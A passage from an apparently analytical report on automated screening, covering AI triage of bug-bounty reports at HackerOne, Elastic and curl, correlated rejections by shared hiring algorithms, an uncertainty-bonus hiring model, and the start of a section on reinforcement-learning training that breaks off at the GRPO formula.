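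These results show that a lottery can be workable and acceptable to many applicants, but not whether it leads to better research. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried a design that could help answer that question. Between 2017 and 2020, a jury chose some of the projects in its Experiment! programme, and the foundation drew others by lot from the proposals judged fundable. A funder that does this can compare the jury's choices with projects the jury passed over. The "la Caixa" Foundation would learn about its AI screen from such a draw only if it included some of the proposals the screen removes.

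## Bug bounties: closing vulnerability reports with AI

In March 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, received almost twice as many reports per day as the "la Caixa" Foundation received grant proposals all year. Its AI agents now close many reports without waiting for a human decision.

In a bug bounty, an organisation promises to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its software. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. The organisation publishes a list of the products and types of flaw that qualify. A researcher sends in a report, and reviewers check whether the flaw is real. If it is, the organisation fixes it and pays a reward based on how serious it is. Reviewers close the other reports as duplicate, informative, not applicable or spam. A duplicate describes a flaw that someone has already reported. An informative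 report contains useful information but needs no security action, and a report is not applicable if it doesn't demonstrate a real problem.

An attempted case here is a report that gets a full check, and a winnable case is one that a full check would confirm. If triage drops a winnable report, the flaw stays in the software until someone else, possibly a criminal, finds it.

### Cheap to write and expensive to check

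According to *Agents vs. agents*, in which the search-software company Elastic describes its own bounty programme, a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report. With AI, writing a report takes very little effort. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

The burden is worse for volunteers. The free program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations and a security team of seven. More than 15% of the reports to its bounty programme used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that rewards would stop at the end of January. He still considered the programme a success, since it had paid over $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

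Three or four team members each spend between half an hour and three hours on a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. When 5% of reports are real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirms, compared with 10 to 80 hours when 15% are real. Crude reports take only minutes to dismiss, but language models produce long, well-written false reports that take much more work.

Both valid and false reports added to the problem in 2026. Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March, 76% more than a year earlier, and that the valid share stayed at about 25%, so the number of real flaws reported had grown about as fast as the number of submissions. By the third quarter, submissions were up 130% from a year earlier.

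### How quickly a good filter can go bad

Stenberg wrote in May 2025 that curl had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). At that time, a filter that closed every report with signs of AI writing would have removed much of the junk and almost no valid reports.

Less than a year later, the same filter would have failed badly. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that almost every submission by then involved AI, that volume was about double the 2025 rate, and that the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%. By December, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. One report that autumn described a high-severity flaw, only the third in curl since 2021, and the team brought its next release forward to fix it. The researcher had probably used AI, since *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other recent posts by Stenberg describe hundreds of reports over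 a few months, all with some AI involvement.

A project that had installed the filter in 2025 might not have noticed the change. It would have closed the new reports unread, so AI-written reports would still have looked worthless in its records.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. Reports dropped when curl stopped paying and moved to another platform, but after curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, reports arrived faster than ever. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI models probably explain more of the improvement than ending the bounty does.

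The standard for a valid report has also changed. In November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The team accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg notes that curl has been raising its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, partly because AI models keep finding combinations of settings that no real user would choose. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, and a model trained on curl's older decisions would accept too many reports today.

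### HackerOne's automatic closures

HackerOne has gradually given its AI more authority. When it launched its triage system in July 2025, HackerOne said that AI identified duplicates and out-of-scope reports and analysts reviewed the rest. Hazen's *We're Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes another HackerOne tool, which estimates how likely a report is to be valid and lists the evidence for and against. That estimate is a prediction of success, although Hazen says reviewers used it to decide where to focus.

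Between July and September 2026, HackerOne expanded automatic closing. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports in a November update that agents now process close to half of all submissions. They close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates, informative or not applicable. If a researcher comments on a report the agents closed, it goes back to a person, and the organisation running the programme can reopen any closed report.

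Faster triage makes users safer, because a critical flaw endangers them while its report waits behind thousands of junk ones. In October, HackerOne triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, and it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. It also hired more analysts, so the improvement isn't all due to the AI agents.

Lee writes that the agents are "matching or beating the accuracy of our human analysts" on these simpler verdicts. Accuracy usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct. When most reports are invalid, an agent can raise this share while wrongly closing more of the valid ones. Suppose 10,000 reports look like simple cases and 200 of them are valid.

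| | Analysts | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports wrongly closed | 40 | 150 |
| Invalid reports wrongly kept open | 260 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 75% |

These numbers are invented, and HackerOne's agents may miss fewer valid reports than its analysts. But HackerOne has published neither a miss rate nor a count of wrong closures, and Lee doesn't explain how the company decides which verdict was correct. If it treats the analyst's decision as correct, agents can match analysts but can't beat them. To show that agents are better, HackerOne would need a stricter standard, such as a second review by senior staff.

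Small error rates matter at this scale. If agents close 20,000 reports a month and 1% of those closures are wrong, they close 200 valid reports. With about 12,000 confirmed reports a month, as in March, the miss rate would be just under 2%, which would be very good by the standards of Kent Police or the "la Caixa" Foundation. If 10% of closures were wrong, the miss rate would be about 14%.

Duplicate reports reduce the harm from wrongly closing a report. Lee notes that several researchers often run AI scanners on the same code, so someone else may soon report the same flaw. This helps less if the agents misjudge the second report for the same reason as the first, or close it as a duplicate of the one they dismissed.

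HackerOne could measure its false omission rate, the share of closed reports that were valid, more easily than most organisations in this report. Checking a random 1% of closures would mean reviewing 200 reports a month, which would take 100 to 200 hours based on Elastic's estimate. If analysts who didn't know the agents' verdict found no valid reports among the 200, the rate would probably be below 1.5%. If they found none for a year, it would probably be below about 0.13%. HackerOne may already do something like this, since it says it carefully measures the agents against its analysts.

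Researchers' comments are a weaker check because, like appeals over liver transplants, they depend on someone being willing to object. A researcher who expects a reward has good reason to object, but a newcomer may assume the decision to close their report was right, and someone with an automated tool can contest every closure with no effort.

Zheng and colleagues provide some public evidence on how often AI models reject valid reports. They tested models on publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, 86% of which were valid. The next table applies the models' error rates to a more typical set of 1,000 reports, of which 250 are valid.

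| Model | Invalid reports closed | Valid reports closed | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 206 of 750 | 22 of 250 | 9% | 10% |
| RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained for this task | 319 of 750 | 11 of 250 | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports to consult | 642 of 750 | 27 of 250 | 11% | 4% |

The last row covers only reports of leaked information, the one category in which Zheng and colleagues tried this method. On those reports, the examples made GPT-5 slightly less likely to reject a valid report and much better at recognising invalid ones. With a filter that accurate, reviewers would avoid reading two-thirds of their reports but miss about a ninth of the real flaws. HackerOne's agents are newer and have far more data, so they may do much better. Disclosed reports may also differ from undisclosed ones.

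### Elastic's second opinion

Elastic built its own system, which relies on Anthropic's Claude models and costs about $2 per report. It works through each report in eight stages:

1. summarise what the researcher claims;
2. judge whether the problem is real or a feature working as designed;
3. ask who could realistically exploit it;
4. check that Elastic still supports the product;
5. score the severity;
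6. decide whether software could reproduce the problem automatically;
7. recommend what to do;
8. look for mistakes in the analysis.

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. A flaw that only an administrator can exploit matters little if it reveals data that administrators can already read.

A second AI reviewer then challenges the first. It scores the severity before seeing the first analysis, so that it won't copy the answer, and checks whether the first model adopted the researcher's description of the problem, as early versions did in more than 30% of analyses. If the two fundamentally disagree, an engineer gets both arguments. For some reports, the system also follows the researcher's steps on a temporary, isolated computer, which confirms the problem about half the time.

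A person makes the final decision on every report that reaches the system, so Elastic argues that the AI's accuracy affects "efficiency, not safety". That is true only if the engineer would notice a wrong rejection. The system is meant to cut the engineer's work from up to an hour to a few minutes, so a report that the AI recommends rejecting gets less than a full check. The people who checked flagged proposals for the "la Caixa" Foundation also made the final decision, but they agreed to remove a proposal that won a grant.

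### What 85% agreement means

Elastic reports that its system matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. This figure has the same problem as HackerOne's accuracy figure. If people had rejected 80% of the reports, a program that rejected everything would have matched 80% of their decisions.

Elastic doesn't publish a miss rate. In an earlier test on a sample of 300 reports, after five rounds of improvement, the system agreed with people 84% of the time, and people had accepted 68% of the reports it recommended accepting. These figures allow a rough calculation of the miss rate, but the result depends on how many of the 300 reports people had accepted, which Elastic doesn't state.

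| Share of reports that people had accepted | Implied miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 62% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 30% | 12% |

In the middle row, people had accepted 75 reports. The system also recommended accepting 75, but only 51 were the same, so it wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 24. Elastic has since improved the system, but the range shows that an agreement rate is a poor guide to how many reports are wrongly rejected.

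Elastic's engineers also wrote and adjusted their rules using the company's entire history of more than 3,300 reports. The 764 reports seem to come from that history, in which case the 85% partly measures performance on reports the engineers had already seen. Elastic acknowledges that performance on new reports is "the number that matters" and plans to publish it.

A more basic objection is that past decisions can be wrong, as they may have been in Kent's records. If the AI recognises a real flaw that an engineer dismissed in 2023, the test counts this as an AI error. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports that described nearly the same problem but got different verdicts. Some of these differences may be justified, since organisations have different rules, but probably not all are.

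Elastic's test computers could help avoid this problem because they can show whether a flaw exists without relying on anyone's opinion. Reproducing a reported flaw costs between $0.80 and $4.90, so testing 200 randomly chosen old rejections would cost less than $1,000. Engineers would still have to judge whether the behaviour was a security problem, and some reports would need old versions of the software. Splunk, which sells data-analysis software, describes another approach, where a reviewer tracks changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrongly matched duplicates. This reveals some mistakes over time, but only in cases that someone looks at again.

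### Raising the bar for whole categories

Elastic's system uses the past acceptance rate of each type of vulnerability, which is below 10% for some types and above 50% for others. It requires stronger evidence for reports of types with low rates, but doesn't reject them automatically. Elastic found that this improved accuracy more than any other change.

The reasoning is sound if the rates are right. Suppose a report contains evidence that is nine times as common in valid reports as in invalid ones. If half of the reports in its category are valid, this one has a 90% chance of being valid. If only 5% are valid, the chance is 32%, and the same evidence is not enough to accept it.

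But the rates can change quickly, as when curl's confirmed share rose from under 5% to over 15% within months. If a category's true rate rose from 5% to 15%, the chance for the report in the example would be 61%, but a system using the old rate would still calculate 32% and recommend rejection. The recorded rate will also be too low for a type of flaw that engineers were once too quick to dismiss, so the system will require too much evidence from everyone who reports it.

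Elastic found an error of this kind in its system, which was rejecting valid reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser. The error became clear only when Elastic tested the system on its whole history of reports, because the sample of 300 contained too few reports of this flaw. Elastic doesn't say whether the acceptance rates caused the error. It fixed the problem by adding examples and adjusting its thresholds by category.

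That test could reveal the error only because people had once accepted those reports. Elastic now plans to use its engineers' decisions on new reports to update the system. Since the engineers will have read the AI's verdict first, the AI could influence the decisions used to update it, a risk that the "la Caixa" Foundation's retraining also faces.

### Two filters in a row

Elastic's system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI marks for validation. This saves money, but it means neither company sees the whole process. Suppose researchers send 1,000 reports, of which 250 are valid. HackerOne's filter closes 20 of the valid reports. Elastic's system and staff then reject 23 of the other 230 and accept 207.

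Elastic misses 23 of 230 valid reports, or 10%, while the whole process misses 43 of 250, or 17%. In general, if the first filter misses a share *a* of valid reports and the second misses a share *b* of those it receives, together they miss 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Elastic can measure only *b* by examining its own decisions.

Agreement will probably be lower in live use than the 85% measured on Elastic's historical reports. Those reports include many obvious rejections that HackerOne's AI would now remove first, and the ones that still reach Elastic are harder to judge. Kent's model may have performed worse for a similar reason, if officers solved the easiest assaults before anyone used the tool.

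Elastic could check the first filter by running its own analysis on 100 randomly chosen reports that HackerOne's AI had held back, and asking engineers to examine any that looked valid. At no more than $1.15 per report, the analysis would cost at most $115. This would miss flaws that both systems wrongly rate as doubtful, but full human checks of a few held-back reports would cover those too.

### Reputation and newcomers

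Some programmes screen researchers by their past record before reading their reports. HackerOne adds 7 points to a researcher's reputation for a report that leads to a fix, leaves it unchanged for an informative one, and deducts 5 for one that is not applicable and 10 for spam. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that the project, which maintains widely used JavaScript software, would accept reports only from people who score at least 1.0 on Signal, another HackerOne measure of past performance. Since 19 February, new researchers with no Signal have had to contact the team through a chat group instead.

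Track records contain useful information. By late 2024, curl had paid for 69 vulnerabilities, and one researcher had found 25 of them. But the payments went to 27 people, so 27 of the 69 (39%) were someone's first reward from curl. Only five people had received more than two. Some of these researchers may have already built a reputation elsewhere, so a rule like Node.js's might not have excluded them all. It would have excluded anyone new to HackerOne, and if every programme adopted it, newcomers would have nowhere to earn a score.

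Wrong closures make this worse. If an agent mistakenly closes a newcomer's first report as not applicable, the newcomer loses 5 points and may not qualify to send the next one. The same loss would barely affect an established researcher.

Human reviewers also seem to favour well-known researchers. Zheng and colleagues found that, among reports a model had judged invalid, people had accepted 59% of those from researchers with high reputations and 31% of those from researchers with low ones. In the 259 pairs of similar reports with different verdicts, the researcher with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of cases and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two researchers had equal reputation scores.

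This may not all be bias. Skilled researchers may describe real flaws in ways that the model misjudges. Accepted reports also raise the reputation scores that the study took from researchers' public profiles, so the verdicts may have caused some of the link. AI trained to agree with these verdicts could still learn to favour established researchers if it sees who wrote the report.

Stenberg complains instead that reputation doesn't stop bad reports because people can open a new account. HackerOne now requires anyone who submits to a paid programme to verify their identity. This makes it harder to abandon a bad record, while still letting in newcomers who have none. For researchers willing to identify themselves, it is a fairer filter than a minimum score.

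### Valid reports that reviewers closed

In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, two researchers reported the same weakness on different websites. It allowed clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real web page inside another so that visitors click on it without knowing. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from the first researcher, who had a reputation score of 8,342, and fixed the problem. Kubernetes, a project that makes software for running other programs, closed the report from the second, who had a score of 44, as informative. The clearest evidence of harm would be an attack that exploited a weakness after AI closed the report about it, but none of the cases they describe involves one.

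People made both decisions, and both may have been right. The Kubernetes reviewers explained that a hidden click on their site couldn't change anything sensitive, which may not have been true of the other site. There is no sign that anyone exploited the weakness.

In another case, a researcher reported that a demonstration video revealed someone's email address. Reviewers accepted the report, but in the study GPT-5 classified it as invalid because the text was short and the model couldn't watch the video. It changed its answer when given an earlier report of the same problem. The mistake did no harm in a test, but an automatic filter would have closed the valid report.

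It is hard to know how common such losses are, because many reports remain private and the victims of an attack may never learn that someone had reported the flaw.

### Reading everything

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, decided in 2025 not to filter reports with AI. A spokesperson said in *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) that it would be difficult to do so without risking the rejection of a legitimate report. Mozilla could easily be cautious because it was rejecting only five or six reports a month, fewer than 10% of the total, and a perfect filter would have saved it only a few hours. Firefox has since joined the projects that report higher volumes.

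The burden is much heavier for projects with more reports and fewer staff. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once, and each may take two to eight hours of unpaid work. A hundred reports would take one person between five weeks and five months of full-time work. The curl team still reads everything, and by May it was receiving more than one report a day. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost every day on reports and worrying about the health of the team.

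Finding more valid reports also helps only if someone fixes the flaws. HackerOne (2026) found that organisations now resolve a report in 62 days on average, down from 135, but that the number of valid reports still waiting rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026. Losing one more minor report makes little difference to an organisation with a long queue of confirmed flaws, but losing a critical one still matters a great deal. Researchers routinely exaggerate how serious their findings are, so it is hard to put critical reports first based on their claims.

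To reduce its workload without predicting which reports were valid, the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Such a pause delays every report by up to a month, but researchers can submit them all afterwards.

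Since 26 October, curl has also asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. If the team decides that a report does not describe a vulnerability, outsiders can read it and dispute the decision. Researchers can also appeal to the international programme that catalogues vulnerabilities, which may list a flaw that curl has rejected. Public reports give attackers more time to use a flaw before it is fixed, so curl still handles the most serious flaws in private.

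## Hiring: applicants rejected everywhere, and an algorithm that tries uncertain ones

When HackerOne's agents wrongly close a report, another researcher may find the same flaw and get a different answer. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another. But this helps only if employers judge people differently, and many now buy screening software from the same few companies. Hiring has the best evidence on how a case ends up being one that nobody attempts, and the most detailed test of an algorithm that deliberately tries cases it is unsure about.

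An attempted case here is an applicant who gets an interview, and a winnable case is one who would get the job if interviewed.

### Five employers, one model

Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects 70% of them. If the employers decide independently, all five reject about 17% of applicants (0.7⁵), compared with 70% if they share one model.

The effect on winnable cases is larger. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects 20% of the people who would have succeeded at any of the five. If the employers decide independently, about three in 10,000 of these people are rejected by all five, compared with 20% if the employers share a model. Each employer's miss rate is the same either way, so no employer could discover the difference by checking its own decisions.

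Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call rejection by every decision-maker a "systemic failure". They measure the problem by dividing the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if decisions were independent. In the example, that ratio is 70 ÷ 17, or about 4.

They also tested what raises the ratio, using German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, though their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, it made the failures overlap less than training each model from scratch did.

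### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in real decisions. It uses about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that a company called pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. Employers usually rejected anyone the model didn't recommend.

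About 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent, about 3% of people with four applications and 0.02% of those with ten would have been rejected every time. Part of the reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at every employer.

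Few people, if any, would be rejected by every model. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for 495 jobs. In simulated applications to related jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study doesn't measure how well the games predict performance at work, so it can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done well in the job.

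Averages across employers also hid racial gaps. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones. The ratio of 0.90 passes the US rule of thumb that no group's rate should be below four-fifths of the highest group's. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the rate for Black applicants was significantly below that standard.

### Don't human screeners share prejudices too?

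*Picking on the Same Person* acknowledges that human managers with similar needs and biases will also reject similar applicants, but argues that bias varies between companies. It cites a study by Patrick Kline and colleagues in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Two biased managers may also reject different members of the same group.

The 2026 study tested this with data from Kline's experiment, which sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised screening.

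This comparison probably overstates the difference between people and algorithms. Kline's team designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed the usual reason employers agree. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent human screeners would also reject some of them everywhere. The applications also never matched exactly, so the researchers had to treat similar ones as coming from the same person. Some of the companies may also have used algorithms. Still, the data suggest that prejudice alone doesn't make human employers reject the same individuals as consistently as one vendor's models do.

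### Different models, same mistakes

Several recent measurements suggest that the problem shrinks less than one might expect when employers use language models from different companies.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

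These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer tests show the same tendency:

- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5, all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, twice the share that the average overlap between pairs of models would predict.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
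- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. Their errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values, and models from the same family were no more alike than others.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés. They simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been a poor fit for the job.

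In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate shared bias from shared good judgement. They asked ten models to choose between two invented applicants, and compared each model before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If each model had chosen at random, the share would have been about 1%.

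Most of the increase seems to come from better selection, since the post-trained models' choices depended more on skills and qualifications. But post-training also made most of the models less favourable to older people. Among older applicants, 20.1% were rejected by nine or more models, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Every model compared the same pair of applicants, so the weaker one lost repeatedly to the same rival. In a real market the rivals would vary, which would probably reduce the overlap in rejections.

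### Does a shared model make anyone worse off?

If 150 people compete for 100 jobs, 50 will not get one, however employers choose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines which candidates end up with jobs. On this view, a shared model mainly changes who is left out.

Kim and colleagues also found some advantages in their simulations when all firms used one model. The people who got jobs were happier with them, because those at the top of the shared ranking had several offers to choose from. The number of applications a person could send mattered less. Someone who sent 30 was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms had random preferences.

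The remaining objection is about fairness over time. With independent screeners, someone who is unlucky this year has a reasonable chance next year, but a shared model can reject the same person every time. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both Bommasani studies, argues that people in this position could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion without just moving it to others.

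Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can also lose, since a more accurate algorithm can leave every firm with worse hires. In their model, two firms each rank candidates using either their own screener or an algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

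Suppose one candidate is outstanding. Each firm's own screener has a 50% chance of ranking this person first, and the algorithm has a 70% chance. Any ranking that doesn't put them first puts them far down.

| | First firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Second firm's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own screeners | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
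| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both do worse when they both use it than when neither does. When both firms use the same ranking, an outstanding candidate has only one chance to be noticed, instead of the two that independent screening would give.

The result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better. If it found the outstanding candidate 80% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two with their own screeners. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they compared language models' choices with human ratings. Firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, even though the models' errors overlapped. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, a shared algorithm poses no grave risk to overall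 welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can avoid much of the loss if they take their competitors into account instead of just following the shared ranking.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

A random check would show an employer whether the kinds of applicant it never interviews would succeed, but Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a more selective method, called an upper-confidence-bound rule. It ranks applicants by the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow:

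score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B measures how unusual the applicant is compared with people the firm has already interviewed:

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

x is the list of facts about the applicant, such as degrees and work history, and x̄ is the average value of each fact. V adds up how much past interviewees differed from the average on each fact and combination of facts. B is large when an applicant differs from the average in a way that few past interviewees did. The multiplier 1.96 is standard for a 95% confidence interval.

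Suppose a firm records only what its applicants studied. It has interviewed 100 people who studied theatre and 2,400 who studied economics. Two more people apply.

| | Economics graduate | Theatre graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of being hired | 20% | 8% |
| Bonus (1.96 × B) | 1 point | 19 points |
| Score | 21 | 27 |

A standard model would interview the economics graduate, but this rule picks the theatre graduate. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, to only 9 points after 300 more interviews with theatre graduates. If 8% of them still get jobs, their score falls to 17 and the rule goes back to picking economics graduates, but if 25% get jobs, their score rises to 34.

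### The test at a large company

Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, yet only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained both models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among applicants from the next 16 months. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had.

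| Among those chosen for interview | Human recruiters | Standard model | Model with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The standard model chose few of them, while the bonus led the other model to choose many, although it wasn't programmed to increase diversity. The 27% hiring rate suggests that this lowered quality very little. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, Black and Hispanic applicants still made up 14% of those chosen by the model with the bonus, and its hiring rate fell slightly. A standard model with a racial quota did no better than the recruiters, probably because the quota made it choose on a fixed schedule regardless of who had applied.

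The recruiters held 2,275 interviews in the test period and made about 230 hires. If the standard model would have found about 730 people who could pass, the recruiters missed at least two-thirds of such applicants. The company had a limited number of jobs, so it wouldn't have hired three times as many people, but it could have filled those jobs with far fewer interviews or raised its standards.

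### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The 32% and 27% are estimates because recruiters had rejected many of the people the models chose, so those applicants' outcomes are unknown. Li and colleagues approached this selective-labels problem in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at applicants who got an interview. They ranked these applicants in two ways, by the model with the bonus and by the recruiters' apparent preferences, and took the top half of each ranking. The company had hired 17% of those who were only in the model's top half, and 6% of those who were only in the recruiters' top half. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected.

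The second method, the standard weighting correction for a skewed sample, produced the hiring rates in the table. It assumes that recruiters didn't act on useful information missing from the data. That is plausible because they never met the applicants and saw little beyond the same standardised forms. The researchers also found that strict recruiters, who should benefit most from any such information, didn't choose people who did better at interview.

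The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the third method compared lenient recruiters with strict ones. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired 8.5% of those in the top half of the bonus model's scores and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. The difference supports the model, but it is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

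Recruiters didn't use the algorithm's advice to decide whom to interview, so it could learn only from applicants they had interviewed anyway. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned from five. The researchers saw little sign of learning during the 16 months, so they ran simulations in which one group of applicants steadily improved. The model with the bonus detected the improvement sooner than the standard one, though a live trial would be a better test.

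Success here also means being hired, so a model can learn the interviewers' prejudices. The company had performance ratings for only 180 of the hired workers in this analysis. Those who better matched the recruiters' preferences were less likely to get a top rating, but the result isn't conclusive because the sample is small and includes only people who passed the interviews.

### When trying uncertain cases pays

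Exploration lowers results at first, which may be why the model with the bonus scored 27% rather than 32%. Li and colleagues note that a standard model may do just as well if a firm already has plenty of data and its applicants don't change.

The benefit of interviewing uncertain applicants depends on how many similar ones apply later, as the theatre graduates show. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that 32% of them would pass an interview and a three-in-four chance that none would, which averages to 8%. Interviewing 50 of them instead of 50 economists yields six fewer expected hires. If the optimistic possibility is true, each later interview with a theatre graduate is 12 percentage points more likely to succeed than one with an economist, so the expected gain is 3 points per later interview. The firm breaks even only if at least 200 more theatre graduates apply, so the experiment isn't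 worthwhile for a small firm that sees five a year.

Quick feedback reduces the number of expected hires the firm gives up. If results arrive within days, the firm can stop after ten straight failures, since a group with a 32% success rate would produce them only 2% of the time. Ten interviews lose the firm 1.2 expected hires, and it breaks even after 40 more applicants. If results take two years, it may have to commit to all 50 before it learns anything.

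Attempts must also take little time and do little harm if they fail. An interview takes a few hours of staff time, and an applicant who wanted the chance loses only an afternoon if it fails. Li and colleagues suggest that the approach could suit university admissions, research funding and lending. Lending is a harder case, because a borrower who can't repay is left in debt.

The argument is weaker still where a failed attempt seriously hurts someone. If surgeons gave a liver to a patient with poor prospects to learn how such patients do, another patient would go without it. Future patients would benefit, while current patients bore the risk. The bonus makes this worse because it favours patients who least resemble past cases, whose outcomes doctors are least able to predict. In bail decisions, the person harmed might be a stranger who never agreed to the experiment.

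Exploration could still be acceptable in medicine, where trials already expose patients to uncertain treatments with their consent and under rules for stopping early. But the formula has no term for harm, so someone would have to add one and decide how much future knowledge is worth. If a patient will die without treatment and wants to try it, an attempt may be justified even without an exploration bonus.

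## Training AI models: the problems that every attempt fails

An AI model usually learns nothing from practising on a problem it can't solve, because the standard training method needs at least one successful attempt. Developers therefore leave many of the hardest problems out of training. By contrast, an employer who interviews an unlikely applicant learns something whether or not the person gets the job.

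Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely and the failed ones less likely.

In this section, a case is a practice problem, and dropping it means leaving it out of training. A winnable case is one the model could learn to solve if developers kept it.

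### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, using a formula set out in *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

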